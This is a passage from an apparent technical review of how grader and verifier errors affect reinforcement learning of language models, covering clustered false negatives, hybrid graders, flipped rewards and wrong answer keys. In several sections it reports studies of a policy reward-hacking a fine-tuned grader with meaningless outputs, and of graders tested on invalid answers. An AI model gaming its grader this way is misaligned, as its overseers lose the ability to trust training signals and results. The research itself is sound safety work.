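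Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured clustering in 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. This is the study behind the correlation of 0.53 between checker errors that Gupta and Joshi cite. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation, ρ, to an effective number of independent rollouts:

8 / (1 + 7ρ) = 8 / 4.71 = 1.70

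Eight rollouts from one problem therefore give less information about the checker's error rate than two rollouts from separate problems. With this correlation, the beta-binomial (a common model of clustered errors) gives about a 5% chance that the checker rejects all four correct rollouts in the example.

The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was 0.69 for square roots, 0.66 for intervals and 0.47 for fractions, but 0.09 for stray whitespace and about zero for units. Whitespace can differ from one rollout to the next, so the checker is likely to accept some correct rollouts. If the correct answer is an interval that the checker cannot parse, every correct rollout may fail.

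The 0.53 probably overstates how much false negatives cluster, partly because of shared difficulty. Xin also calculated it from the checkers' verdicts without using the human labels collected for another part of the study, and the paper does not explain how it separated checker errors from wrong answers.

About 65% of Xin's groups gave no signal, probably in most cases because the problem was too easy or too hard for the policy. Replacing exact text matching with the most flexible of four rule-based checkers lowered the share only from 67.0% to 64.8%. A better rule-based checker therefore recovers few of these groups on ordinary training problems, far fewer than the 15% of problems that regrading recovered on TinyV's specially chosen set.

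Clustering limits the remedies for the problems it affects. Sampling more rollouts doesn't help if the checker rejects the correct answer in every form the policy writes. Correcting updates for a known error rate doesn't help either, because eight identical rewards stay identical after the same correction and still produce no update. The policy can learn from such a problem only if the grader can recognize the answer, the reference answer is rewritten in a form the grader can read, or another reward ranks the rejected solutions.

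## One 7B model trained under rule, hybrid and fine-tuned graders

TinyV lets a small model overrule a rule-based checker's rejections, so a policy that learns to exploit the small model gets the full reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that learned to exploit a similar grader. They first measured each grader's accuracy, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems several times, changing only the grader. A grader they had fine-tuned to be more accurate led to the only run that collapsed.

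The paper is a revision of *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, and the two versions report slightly different results. The figures below come from the revision unless attributed to the earlier version.

### A test with 8,000 answers

The team took 1,000 problems from each of four training collections and had models of different strengths write two solutions to each. GPT-4o compared the 8,000 final answers with the reference answers and marked them right or wrong.

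The revision expands the comparison of GPT-4o's marks with those of two people from 200 solutions to 1,000, including 200 on general science, and reports almost the same agreement (a kappa of 0.93). Agreement was highest on the DeepScaleR collection (0.96) and lowest on Skywork-OR1 and the science questions (0.91). The two annotators were classmates who followed the same written instructions as GPT-4o. Their agreement with GPT-4o means that it compares answers much as a person would, but the comparison does not test whether the reference answers are right.

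Three rule-based checkers then graded the answers of the strongest solver, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At least 98.8% of the answers they accepted were correct. The table gives the share of correct answers that each checker accepted.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl's own checker | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
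| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

The paper's 86% average recall for rule-based checkers matches only the checker in the first row, which mostly compares text. The other two can do some algebra and average 92% and 93%.

Math-Verify also rejected more correct answers from strong solvers than from weak ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong solvers can do the harder problems, whose answers are harder for a program to compare. In one example, the reference answer is the binomial coefficient "*n* choose 4" and the solver writes it out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A checker may therefore become less accurate during training because the policy improves. On the general science questions, the three checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

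### What the second grader sees

To recheck Math-Verify's rejections in the main hybrid run, the team used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with no extra training in grading.

On DeepScaleR, only about 7% of the rejected answers that reached this model were correct. The model accepted half of the correct ones, and 70% of all the answers it accepted were correct. So out of 1,000 rejected answers, it would accept about 35 of the 70 correct ones and about 15 of the 930 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 1.6%.

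The hybrid raised recall on DeepScaleR from 93.5% to 96.8% but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. On Skywork-OR1, precision fell further, to 95.4%. Used alone, the small model accepted only 77.4% of correct answers on DeepScaleR, partly because small models can overthink simple comparisons.

### The training runs

The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems without prior supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Each step used 1,024 problems with eight rollouts per problem, and each run took about three days on 32 GPUs. The table gives the scores of the best checkpoint from each run. "General-verifier" is a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that another team fine-tuned.

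| Grader | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | Olympiad Bench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 88.2% | 64.6% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 0.3% | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| Math-Verify | 92.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% | 15.3% | 62.3% | 55.0% |
| Hybrid, untuned model | 93.3% | 82.4% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 20.4% | 64.1% | 57.3% |
| Hybrid, general-verifier | 92.5% | 82.0% | 43.0% | 40.9% | 18.4% | 65.2% | 57.0% |
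| Hybrid, the team's fine-tuned model | 93.0% | 79.8% | 40.4% | 40.1% | 17.8% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

Training with Math-Verify alone raises the 7B model's score by 14 points, and adding the untuned model as a grader raises it by another 2.3. Nearly two thirds of that extra gain comes from AIME and Minerva Math. The AIME gain is equivalent to solving about one and a half more problems out of 30.

With one run per grader on these problems, chance could explain some of the difference. But training with general-verifier also beat training with Math-Verify on other problem collections, by 1.9 points with Skywork-OR1 and by 3.6 points on a science test after training on general science. The advantage was largest where Math-Verify rejected the most correct answers, as expected if false negatives were limiting the policy's improvement.

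### A smaller lead in the revision

In the earlier version, the average was 39.8% before training, 55.1% with Math-Verify and 58.3% with the untuned hybrid, so the hybrid led by 3.2 points, not 2.3.

A change in how the team scored AMC can explain the whole difference. The revision averages 32 attempts at each AMC problem. If the earlier version used one attempt at each of the 40 problems, with 12, 25 and 28 correct, and the other five scores stayed the same, the resulting averages match the old ones to within rounding. Three more correct AMC answers would then have made up more than a third of the hybrid's original lead.

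The lead also depends on which grader scores the final test. When GPT-4o replaced the rule-based program, the original lead shrank from 3.2 to 2.0 points. Nearly all of the change came from Minerva Math, a set of university-level questions, where the hybrid's policy went from 3.7 points ahead to 3.3 points behind. Because Minerva Math is one of six tests, that 7-point swing lowered the average lead by about 1.2 points.

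The program had apparently rejected more correct Minerva answers from the policy trained with Math-Verify. This is somewhat surprising, because that policy had earned rewards only for answers a program could read. If GPT-4o's grades changed the revised results by the same amount, the hybrid's lead would be only about one point.

### When the reward rose and accuracy fell

The team next tried to improve the 1.5-billion-parameter grader. They collected a strong model's answers to 1,000 problems and had GPT-4o mark them. The small grader then judged the same answers several times, and the team fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's.

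Fine-tuning improved the grader's results on the static test. Averaged over the four collections, its recall on answers that Math-Verify had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%.

Training with this grader went normally for about 450 steps. Then the training reward jumped, while the reward based on GPT-4o's grades did not rise with it and later fell steeply. Test accuracy also fell. The policy had begun to produce meaningless outputs that the grader marked as correct. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't show the collapse.

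The same thing happened on other problems. On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards diverged at about step 400, and the policy scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% when trained with Math-Verify alone. On general science, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy scored slightly below the base model on the science test (35.9% against 36.4%).

A rule-based first stage does not prevent this. Math-Verify correctly rejects a meaningless answer, but in the hybrid system every rejected answer goes to the model grader, which can still give it the full reward.

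### Why the static test missed the problem

On the static test, the hybrid with the fine-tuned grader scored almost the same as the hybrid with the untuned grader. On DeepScaleR, its precision was 98.3%, compared with 98.6% for the untuned version, and its recall was 97.3%, compared with 96.8%. These figures gave no indication that only one of the two training runs would collapse.

The test and the grader's fine-tuning data both contained ordinary attempts at the problems. During training, the policy can move away from such answers towards anything that earns a reward. It also produces far more outputs than a test can cover, about 3.7 million by step 450 at 8,192 rollouts per step. A strange output that appears once in 10,000 rollouts would probably be missing from a test of 2,000 answers, but it would turn up in most training steps. If the grader accepts it, the policy becomes more likely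 to write something similar.

A static test measures a grader's error rate on the answers that were common when the test was collected, but training changes which answers are common. Gupta and Joshi cite a model grader that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak solver's wrong solutions but only 17% of a stronger solver's. They add that nobody has directly measured how much static tests understate the errors that a policy can exploit during reinforcement learning.

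### Testing graders with invalid answers

After the collapse, Huang and colleagues tested 16 model graders on deliberately invalid answers to 471 problems. They used 13 kinds of invalid answer, two of which the policy had discovered during training. The table shows the average share of invalid answers that each of four graders accepted, and the result of training a policy with that grader.

| Model grader | Writes out its reasoning | Invalid answers accepted | Result in training |
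|---|---|---|---|
| The team's fine-tuned model, 1.5B | Yes | 18.8% | Exploited in all three runs |
| The untuned model, 1.5B | Yes | 12.3% | No sign of exploitation in one run |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | Yes | 7.7% | No sign of exploitation in three runs |
| xVerify, 3B | No | 0.4% | No sign of exploitation in one run |

This test would have correctly identified the riskiest grader. Fine-tuning had made that grader worse at rejecting invalid answers but better at judging ordinary ones. General-verifier was also fine-tuned, though, so fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect.

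The untuned model's result is weak evidence that it is a safe grader. The model accepted about one invalid answer in eight, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. The result also comes from only one run. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained on MATH with a model grader collapsed with 5 of 10 random seeds, so a single run could easily have made that grader look safe.

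Larger models are not always better at rejecting invalid answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the invalid answers, but the math-specialized model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

### Verdicts without written reasoning

xVerify returns only a verdict, whereas the other three graders in the table first write out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why this might help. A grader that writes before deciding can pick up misleading text from the answer, carry it into its own reasoning and end up with the wrong verdict. Training a grader only to separate right answers from wrong ones may also teach it to ignore irrelevant wording.

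The training run with xVerify partly supports this. At seven checkpoints up to step 550, the training reward was never more than 0.004 above the reward based on GPT-4o's grades. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, the highest score of any DeepScaleR run. Its AIME accuracy fell from 18.6% at step 300 to 16.2% at step 400 before recovering, although the paper describes it as rising steadily. The paper doesn't report this run's results on the other five tests.

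The comparison also doesn't show whether omitting written reasoning made xVerify robust. xVerify is twice as large as the other three graders, and its training data was different. A fairer test would train one model on the same verdicts with and without written reasoning. The TinyV paper compared two such versions and got similar policies from both.

Even so, Huang and colleagues' advice is sensible. They recommend a rule-based checker where its precision and recall are both high, and a hybrid where the rule-based checker misses too many correct answers. If training needs a model as a grader at all, they recommend one that gives only a verdict.

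### VerifyBench and the training results behind it

Huang and colleagues found that a small gain in accuracy could come with a much worse training run, though a larger difference may still be informative. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. At least two people judged every solution, and a third settled any disagreement.

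Because half of the solutions are correct, a grader's accuracy on this test converts directly to J (recall minus the false-positive rate):

J = 2 × accuracy − 1

A grader that guesses has 50% accuracy and a J of 0. The team used five of the graders to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on DeepMath-103K.

| Grader used in training | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 |
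| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |

The policy improved clearly with the two graders that scored 92% or more. Yan and colleagues report that training with weaker model graders, the best of which scored 81%, could leave the policy worse than it started. Random grading errors should only slow learning when J is positive, so the policy may have learned from systematic errors. Yan and colleagues list reward hacking as a problem they did not examine.

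These results don't establish a general accuracy threshold between 81% and 92%, because they come from one policy and five graders, and because a grader's overall accuracy can differ from its accuracy on a particular training set. Math-Verify, for example, was 67.0% accurate overall. It correctly judged 85.6% of the solutions with numerical answers, but only 55.0% of those to multiple-choice questions and 51.6% of those with answers in words, which it was not designed to read. On a training set with only numerical answers, it would be much more accurate than 67.0%.

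VerifyBench also measures how much a reference answer helps. Without one, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 81.1% to 62.1%.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's grades to detect reward hacking. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of the solutions, with a kappa of 0.86, slightly lower than in their own check. Its accuracy was only 72.6% on VerifyBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 solutions on which five strong models had split three to two. Rejecting every solution would have been almost as accurate, since 70.9% of them were incorrect. GPT-4o's grades are therefore good enough to reveal a collapse, but much less reliable on disputed answers.

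### The other VerifyBench

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a different test with the same name. It has 3,989 difficult questions from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with solutions by QwQ-32B that average over 4,500 tokens. Human annotators labelled each solution, with agreement scores between 0.88 and 0.92.

Mathematics was among the harder subjects for graders. Qwen3-14B had the highest accuracy in math, at 85.4%, but scored 97.0% in physics. The test also included xVerify and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader. The published percentages fit 999 math solutions, 362 of them correct, from which we can calculate how many wrong solutions each grader accepted.

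| Grader | Accuracy in mathematics | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 80.1% | 12% | 0.68 |
| xVerify, 3B | 81.2% | 56.9% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model, 1.5B | 76.2% | 81.2% | 27% | 0.55 |

The fine-tuned grader is slightly better than xVerify by J, but a policy exploited it in all three of its training runs and did not exploit xVerify. The fine-tuned grader accepts about a quarter of wrong solutions, while xVerify rejects more than two fifths of correct ones. xVerify's strictness does less harm in a hybrid system than the table would lead one to expect, because the rule-based checker has already accepted most of the correct answers.

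In this comparison, Li and colleagues gave every grader the prompt written for xVerify, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. The graders also received whole solutions, whereas in Huang and colleagues' training runs they received only the extracted answer.

### Near-perfect scores on simple cases

Graders do much better when the answers are short and the differences clear. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b compared reference answers with exact copies, altered answers and reformatted versions with the same meaning. It was right in 98.7% of 159 cases based on AIME 2025 and 99.1% of 114 based on MATH-500. The same model scored 94.8% on Yan and colleagues' main test and 84.3% on VerifyBench-Hard.

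It made only three errors in the AIME and MATH cases, each time by accepting a blank answer. These two sets contained 60 blank answers, so it accepted 5% of them. This hardly matters when evaluating finished solutions, but in training, a policy could learn to leave the answer blank on problems it can't solve. The team's own program prevents this error with a simple rule that marks blank answers as wrong whatever the grader's verdict.

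## Randomly flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

A policy can learn to exploit a grader that accepts blank answers, but some other grading errors have no pattern to learn. In the simplest model of such errors, the grader reverses its verdict with a fixed probability, regardless of the solution. A short calculation gives the average effect of these flips on GRPO.

### How much of the signal survives

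Let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. A wrong solution then earns an average reward of *a*, and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. If r* is the true reward, either 0 or 1, one formula covers both cases:

average training reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r*

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. Since every rollout's average reward includes the same *a*, it cancels. This leaves the difference that error-free grades would give, multiplied by

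J = 1 − a − b

This is the J used earlier to compare graders, recall minus the false-positive rate, because recall is 1 − *b*.

Suppose the checker accepts wrong answers with probability a = 0.1 and rejects correct ones with probability b = 0.3, and two of eight rollouts are correct. The correct rollouts earn 0.7 on average, the wrong ones 0.1, and the whole group 0.25. Subtracting the group average leaves +0.45 for correct rollouts and −0.15 for wrong ones, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 under error-free grading. Both are 60% of their error-free size, which matches J = 1 − a − b = 0.6. The average reward is the same as under error-free grading because the false positives and false negatives balance in this example, so the training curve would look normal.

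In any single update, some wrong solutions are rewarded and some correct ones aren't. Over many updates these errors mostly cancel out, leaving a weaker signal that still favors correct solutions.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor, because random flips also change how much the grades vary. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the surviving share of the signal is then

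J × (standard deviation of the true rewards / standard deviation of the training rewards)

The table applies this formula to three graders that all have a J of 0.6.

| Error rates | Policy solves 2% | Policy solves 50% | Policy solves 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0.4 | 77% | 65% | 17% |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | 27% | 61% | 18% |
| a = 0.4, b = 0 | 17% | 65% | 77% |

On a hard problem, nearly all the grades should be 0. False positives scatter 1s among the wrong solutions, which raises the standard deviation and shrinks every advantage. False negatives lower the standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges the advantage of the rare correct solution that the grader accepts. On an easy problem, false negatives raise the standard deviation and false positives lower it. The formula assumes large groups. With eight rollouts, the gap on the 2% problem is smaller, with 61% of the signal remaining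 under false negatives alone and 44% under false positives alone.

### Slower learning or collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this calculation to a whole training run. They follow *w*, the share of the policy's solutions to a problem that are wrong. In the simplest case, with small updates and one kind of correct and one kind of wrong solution, it changes at the rate

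dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the training rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above 0, wrong solutions die out. If it is 0, the policy drifts without learning, and if it is below 0, wrong solutions take over.

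If training includes no penalty for drifting from the original model, the size of J affects only the speed of learning, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that a run with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps to get equally far. With such a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the original model.

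To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. Each run had 1,410 steps, eight rollouts per problem and no penalty. The scores are averages of five runs. Before this training, the model scored 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
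| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

J correctly predicts the direction of change in every row, but not the speed. A J of −0.1 should change the policy more slowly than a J of 0.3, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and scored 0 even when they might have been correct. That would have pushed J further below zero.

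The two runs with a J of 0.3 agree with the calculation for hard problems. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, groups of eight keep 33% of the signal with only false negatives and 27% with only false positives. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their result about late training, but that result implies the opposite, since wrong solutions eventually die out faster without false negatives.

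*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 48.4 over six benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives.

Naturally occurring errors can also be this mild. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with incomplete program tests, which accept many wrong programs but accept correct ones more often. As the theory predicts for a positive J, the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common in any of three model families.

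Rad and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computing closes the gap, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The accuracy gap persisted. However, the extra computing went into more rollouts per problem, which make each update less random but don't restore the part of the average signal that J removes. This is therefore only an indirect test of longer training.

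### Flipping a whole question or a single rollout

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards by question, so that every wrong solution to a selected question earned 1 and every correct one earned 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using proximal policy optimization, with four rollouts per question and no penalty for drift. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 0.2, but the model's score on MATH-500 peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Training failed when 50% of questions were flipped, which makes J 0.

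Most of the model's climb from about 5% didn't depend on correct grades, so the result shows less tolerance of flipped rewards than it seems to. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "we know that", and the score peaked at 70.21% before the solutions grew too long and it declined. Gupta and Joshi cite gains for a Qwen model even from purely random rewards. Checking answers correctly added about 5.6 points over rewarding phrases, while the run with 40% flips added only 1.8. Each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the exact fraction means little, but the flips may have removed much of the benefit of checking answers.

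Flipped rewards hurt Llama-3.1-8B far more than the Qwen models. Its MATH-500 score fell to 0 when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Even without flips, it did much worse than the Qwen models. J describes the average of many small updates, and a model that gains little from correct grades may suffer lasting damage from the randomness in those updates before the average has any effect.

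Lv and colleagues expected flips of single rollouts to do less harm than flips of whole questions, because flipping single rollouts would only make the rewards sparser. Evidence from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, suggests the opposite. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. With up to 20% of groups (all the rollouts for one question) corrupted, the score stayed within 1 point of the clean run, and at 30% it stayed within about 2 points. Gupta and Joshi, citing what seems to be an earlier version of the paper, report that flipping 10% of single rollouts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

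One explanation comes from GRPO's formula. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of its advantages without changing their size, so flipping 10% of groups preserves 80% of the average signal on every problem. If all eight rollouts are wrong, the flip turns eight 0s into eight 1s, which still produces no update. If each rollout instead has an independent 10% chance of a flip, at least one of the eight wrong solutions earns a reward 57% of the time, and the policy is updated on a problem that should have produced no update.

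### Losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points

El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped the rewards of single rollouts at random, but their results were much worse and varied widely. They mainly used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives some of their accuracies.

| Policy and test | No errors | a = 0.1, b = 0.2 (J = 0.7) | a = 0.3, b = 0.4 (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
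| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.33% | 69.40% | 62.21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.69% | 59.84% | 50.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.93% | 39.70% | 34.24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76% | 51.01% | 52.56% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24% | 39.49% | 24.87% |

The losses range from 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B at a J of 0.3 to 30.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.1, which the table leaves out.

Three training settings probably made the losses larger. Training used a fixed number of passes through the data, so a policy that learned more slowly ended with lower accuracy. It also penalized drift from the original model and omitted GRPO's usual clipping of large updates. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring the clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noisy training by about 6 points.

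The penalty's effect is easy to work out if we treat each problem separately. With noisy rewards, the policy maximizes J times the true reward minus β times the penalty, where β is the penalty's weight. A J of 0.3 therefore has the same effect as making the penalty 3.3 times as heavy. The odds of a correct solution end up at

final odds = original odds × e^(J/β)

If the model originally solves a problem 20% of the time and the penalty is heavy (β = 0.5), its final success rate is 65% with error-free grades and 31% with a J of 0.3. Longer training would not close this gap. With β = 0.01, both rates are practically 100%. So although the penalty guarantees some loss, as El Mansouri and colleagues prove, it can explain a large loss only if it is heavy.

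None of this explains why Qwen3-4B lost more than half its accuracy under the same error rates that hardly affected Llama-3.2-3B. Lv and colleagues had found Qwen models to be the more robust ones. The effect of a given J evidently depends on the model.

### Corrections for known error rates

A designer who knows how often the grader errs should be able to adjust the updates to account for the errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

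The backward correction replaces each reward with one whose average equals the true reward, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If the checker accepts wrong solutions at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, an accepted solution gets (1 − a)/J and a rejected one gets −a/J, where J = 1 − a − b. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, these rewards are 1.5 and −0.167. A correct solution then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0. The designer must know both error rates, and the new rewards become large when J is small. At a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, they are +6 and −4.

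The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, *b*. It weights accepted solutions by *b* and rejected ones by *b* − 1, so the average update points in the right direction but may be too small. With *b* = 0.3, the weights are +0.3 and −0.7. A correct solution then averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so mistaken rejections don't penalize it on average. A wrong solution averages −J, or −0.6 in this example. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

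Ordinary GRPO would cancel both corrections when it converts rewards to advantages. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues therefore apply them after that step. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small model. Unlike TinyV, which overturns individual rejections, this model only has to estimate the overall rate accurately.

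When Cai and colleagues introduced false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a plain rule-based reward.

El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction with Dr. GRPO. Because that method still subtracts the group's mean, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This offsets the shrinkage and makes the drift penalty relatively lighter, but it gives no information about which rewards were wrong. In one case, with Llama-3.2-1B, the corrected run beat training without errors (71.04% against 65.69%). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but the larger effective updates may simply have suited that model better.

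In a later experiment, two existing reward models replaced the random flips, and correcting for their estimated error rates raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. These rates were estimated on a fifth of the training problems, which were set aside, with numbers altered in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, so the real false-positive rate could be higher than the estimate.

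### Wrong labels that were right

A grader can also err because the reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this with a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built for *Spurious Rewards* (2025). The dataset pairs DeepScaleR problems with wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on these wrong answers had appeared to work almost as well as training on correct ones, with MATH-500 scores within 5 points of each other.

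Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using Math-Verify, and asked GPT-5 to judge the labels that still seemed wrong. In all, 16.4% of the labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checker had not recognized an equivalent form. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Zhu and Kang found no errors in a final sample of 100 of GPT-5's verdicts.

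Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the cleaned set with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and no drift penalty. When trained on wrong answers, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than when trained on correct ones. The model trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

The average loss across the tests grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. At that rate, the 16.4% of labels that were correct would have added only about 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier, more favorable result to these correct labels, but the labels probably explain only part of the difference.

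### When the key repeats the model's mistake

Suppose the problem is to count the handshakes when four people all shake hands with one another. The answer is 6, but a solver who counts each handshake twice gets 12. Of eight rollouts, two give 6, four give 12 and two give other numbers. If the answer key lists 12, the four rollouts that gave 12 get an advantage of +1, and the other four, including the two correct ones, get −1.

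For this problem, recall is 0 and the false-positive rate is four out of six, so J is −0.67. The same error recurs each time the problem comes up, and each update makes 12 more common. Under random flips with a positive J, a solution ending in 6 would sometimes lose its reward but would earn more on average than one ending in 12.

An average J for the whole dataset hides this. If half the keys are wrong, J is 1 on the problems with a correct key and negative on those whose wrong key the policy can match, but the average may still be well above 0.

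*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong key has this effect only if some rollouts agree with it. Keys taken from the model's own mistakes are easy to match. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the policy earned about 2.5 times as much reward with the wrong keys as with correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. It still scored slightly higher than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points lower with several attempts, apparently because training had reinforced its usual responses at the expense of alternatives that sometimes worked.

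Zhu and Kang found that random keys pushed the policy well below the untrained model. Such keys should do less harm by the reasoning above, since a policy will rarely hit on an arbitrary number between 1 and 1,000. One possible reason for the drop is that GRPO magnifies rare successes. If one rollout out of 16 matches the key by luck, it gets an advantage of +3.87.

Lv and colleagues also flipped the rewards for whole questions, but their flips rewarded every wrong answer to a question rather than one in particular. Their policy also had little chance to learn a mistake through repetition. The results they show cover 150 steps of 128 questions, or 19,200 questions from a set of 57,000, which is less than one full pass, whereas Zhu and Kang's policy went through the same wrong keys three times.

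This difference also explains why the corrections fail. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong keys, 50%, and it did no better than plain GRPO. Four other variants, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, also did no better, and all five methods stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct keys. A correction based on a single error rate applies the same weights to every problem, so the update still favors 12 wherever the key lists 12. Reversing that preference would require knowing which keys are wrong.

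Human mistakes in answer keys can do just as much harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original queries than on the corrected ones, and the forward correction did not reliably help here either.

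## Systematic grading errors planted in an arithmetic task

A flaw in the grader can affect every problem if the policy can trigger it with something that fits into any solution, such as a particular word, whereas a wrong answer key affects only its own problem. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on the problem and the solution. The rate of such errors can change during training as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them, while the rate of random flips stays the same.

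Systematic errors in real graders are hard to study because nobody has a full list of them. Egashira and colleagues therefore added known errors to a grader that otherwise makes no mistakes.

### Sums with an exact grader

The task was to calculate sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can generate in unlimited numbers and grade exactly. The policies were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B. Each step used 64 new problems with four rollouts per problem, and a full run had 500 steps. The team set the difficulty so that a run without grading errors would raise the share of correct rollouts from about 0.2 to 0.9, leaving plenty of room to see each error's effect.

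The flawed grader supplied the training reward, while the exact grader recorded the true reward for the same rollouts. The table gives each trained policy's accuracy on 500 new problems, averaged over 16 attempts.

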